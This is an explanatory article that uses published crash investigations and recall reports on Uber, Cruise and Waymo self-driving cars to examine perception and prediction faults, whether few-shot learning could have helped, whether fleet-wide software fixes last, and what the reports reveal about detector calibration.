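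Once the system recognised the emergency, it held off braking for one second to check whether the danger was real, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber hadn't designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. The NTSB accepted that a short delay can make technical sense in an experimental system, but found that these choices removed layers of protection.

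Braking too readily is also risky. NHTSA investigated Cruise, another driverless taxi company, after three rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind.

Uber relied on its operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB said an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. It also named inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes involving driver-assistance systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

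After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake hard even if it can't avoid the collision. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its newer software. The software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is Uber's own result, and we can't tell which changes mattered because the new version contained many. Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they made the changes, so the test is similar to testing a detector on its training data.

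A person pushing a bicycle isn't a rare sight in a city, though the configuration may have been unfamiliar to the detector. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing between intersections. In an earlier incident involving a more unusual object, one of Uber's test cars hit a bent bollard sticking out of a bicycle lane into its path. The NTSB doesn't explain whether the system failed to detect the bollard or misjudged it.

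### A bendy bus and a backwards pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the system had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. When the rear section then hid the front one, the system assumed that the front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow, even though the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

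This was a motion prediction fault. Uber's system discarded past information it needed, whereas Cruise's relied on an outdated assumption about something it could no longer see. A benchmark that scores single frames would have missed both problems.

Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called a repeat "extremely unlikely" but said the software had not performed well enough, according to IoT World Today's *GM’s Cruise Recalls Self-Driving Taxis, Updates Software After Crash*.

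The Waymo case involved a stranger arrangement of vehicles. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup along the centre turn lane, with the pickup angled partly into the lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, nobody was hurt, and neither Waymo car had passengers.

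Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to incorrect motion prediction. The pickup's rearmost axle was turned to one side, so the pickup never swung back into line behind the truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch". Waymo doesn't reveal what class the system gave the pickup or where it predicted the pickup would go. The company mentions only a prediction fault, although the laboratory results on rotated objects might suggest a classification fault.

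Waymo described the situation as "exceptionally rare", yet it caused two collisions within minutes. The pickup was rare, but all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car mishandles an object, the next car to encounter it is likely to mishandle it too. In an estimate of the failure rate, the two collisions are therefore closer to one independent encounter than to two.

### Poles, chains and gates

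A wooden utility pole is about as ordinary as a road object can be. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car hit one at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
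- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. Here the system detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it. The pole's location was unusual, because most poles stand behind a kerb, where a car never plans a path. Waymo updated the software on all 672 vehicles to change how it responds to poles, and added the missing edges to the map.

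NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024 with *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), which lists 22 incidents. Seventeen were crashes, including some with gates, chains and parked vehicles. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency wrote that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. It attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, without distinguishing between the two.

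The cars could well have failed to detect the chains. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a chain 2 centimetres thick is one pixel thick at 20 metres, and few laser beams would hit it. A gate is much larger, but it may have been open when Waymo mapped the road. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars handle traffic control devices, including gates and chains, that have moved since it mapped the road.

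### School buses and a flooded road

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along the bus's left side past the extended stop arm.

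Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in how its cars responded to school buses they had detected. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The fault involved both motion prediction and planning, and in a sense it was caused by the bus's priority status. Waymo received 12 citations in seven weeks and knew of no collisions. It updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November.

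Cars still passed school buses after that. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out, then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

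A system that is unsure about an object should ask for help, although nothing published shows whether a low confidence score triggered the question here. In this case the human made the classification error. A vehicle that hands over its doubtful cases is only as reliable on those cases as the person who answers, who sees the scene from far away and has little time.

The flooded road case shows a clearer planning fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to drive through and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive if flooding is likely, and was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

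### Would better recognition have helped?

Few-shot learning improves classification and sometimes detection, so comparing the faults in these crashes and recalls shows how much of the problem it could address. The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts.

| Case | Detected? | Where the fault lay | Could a few more labelled examples have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, woman with bicycle | Yes | Classification, prediction and planning | Partly |
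| Cruise, articulated bus | Yes | Prediction | Probably not |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Apparently | Prediction | Only if the prediction used the new class |
| Waymo, utility pole | Yes | Estimate of harm, and the map | Perhaps |
| Waymo, chains and gates | Unclear | Detection or planning | Probably, for some |
| Waymo, school buses in 2025 | Yes | Prediction and planning | No |
| Waymo, Austin, 12 January 2026 | Yes | Remote agent's answer | Perhaps, for the bus's signals |
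| Waymo, flooded road | Yes | Planning | No |

Chains are the best candidate for few-shot learning, because they look much like one another, as traffic cones do, and Waymo could collect examples from its own collisions. But an occupancy map that marks the space as blocked would also work.

In Tempe, a detector that had learned "person pushing a bicycle" from ten examples might have kept the woman in one class throughout, which would have preserved her earlier positions. But few-shot classes tend to get unstable scores and overlap with similar common classes, so the new class could instead have given the system one more label to switch between. Uber's change to the tracking is the safer remedy because it works whatever the label is.

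In the case of the towed pickup, labelled examples would help only if the prediction software treated towed vehicles differently from others. Someone would also have to write or train that part of the software, which needs examples of how towed vehicles move as well as what they look like.

Serious cases don't always involve unfamiliar objects. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the child had minor injuries. Pedestrians are the best-studied class after cars. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been more cautious so close to a school. Cruise's November 2023 recall also had little to do with recognising rare objects. It covered 950 vehicles that might try to pull over after a crash when they should have stayed where they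 were (NHTSA, 2023). NHTSA then closed its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

### Do fleet-wide fixes last?

Operators reply that a recall spreads the fix to every car. Waymo stressed that it had updated its entire fleet more than a month before it filed the recall over the towed pickup. Updating every car is an advantage over human drivers, who learn mostly from their own mistakes, but whether it makes the fleet safer depends on whether similar failures recur.

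The record on towed vehicles is encouraging but limited. Waymo's recalls over poles, barriers, school buses and floods concern other faults, but recall reports wouldn't necessarily mention another minor collision with a towed vehicle.

Waymo took longer to address collisions with barriers. It was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024, but collisions continued until at least 11 December. Waymo released the decisive update between 7 November and 26 December, so it is unclear whether the car in that last collision had it. Waymo states that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions but gives no rate. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the recalls over poles and barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

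School buses are the clearest case of a problem recurring after a recall. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district has counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars, and that they continued after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March 2026, more than four months after the update. The safety researcher Phil Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem.

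Waymo's update may still have fixed the fault it targeted. On 12 January the car drove on because of the agent's answer, not because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus. A recall removes one cause, but the same behaviour can return through another and be just as dangerous to children at a bus stop.

Updates can also spread new faults. The school bus problem appeared with the August 2025 release, and the fault behind Cruise's bus collision appeared with a January 2023 release. In both cases, the company's pre-release tests missed a fault that showed up on public roads within weeks or months.

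Judging Waymo by incident counts alone would be unfair because its fleet has grown so much. Its February 2024 recall covered 444 vehicles, and its May 2026 recall covered 3,791, more than eight times as many. If each car had become a quarter as likely to fail, the fleet would still have about twice as many failures. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by October 2025. At that rate, the fleet would meet a situation that arises once in a million miles about twice a week, while someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years.

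### Were the detectors overconfident?

The published documents don't support reading these cases as evidence of overconfidence. The timeline in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the class and predicted path at each moment, but no confidence scores. The recall reports from Cruise and Waymo don't contain any either, and they leave the field for the cause of the defect empty or mark it "not reported". Waymo's damage score for the utility pole is the closest to a confidence score, but it concerns harm rather than the object's class, and Waymo published only that it was low.

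The constant switching between labels by Uber's system before the impact is consistent with either overconfident scores or poor use of reasonable ones. If the scores 2.6 seconds before the impact were, for example, 0.40 for bicycle, 0.35 for vehicle and 0.25 for other, the wrong label would not be a sign of miscalibration. The weakness would be in the next step, which used only the winning label and ignored its narrow margin. If the score for bicycle was instead 0.95, and the score for vehicle had been 0.95 a moment earlier, overconfidence would be a better explanation.

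Even if a crash report published a confidence score of 0.95, that score wouldn't show whether the detector was calibrated. A calibrated detector gets 50 of every 1,000 detections with that score wrong. Investigators look mostly at drives on which something went wrong, so they would find many of the 50 errors and few of the 950 correct detections. Crash records would therefore make any detector look overconfident, however well calibrated it was. Measuring calibration also requires scores from drives without incidents.

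NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo for some of the missing information. The agency wants to know how often each car has encountered a stopped school bus. It also wants an explanation of each incident, with additional views of the perception and planning data where the video isn't enough. NHTSA could use the number of encounters to calculate a failure rate for school buses. To check calibration, it would also need the confidence scores that the cars gave to the buses they stopped for correctly.
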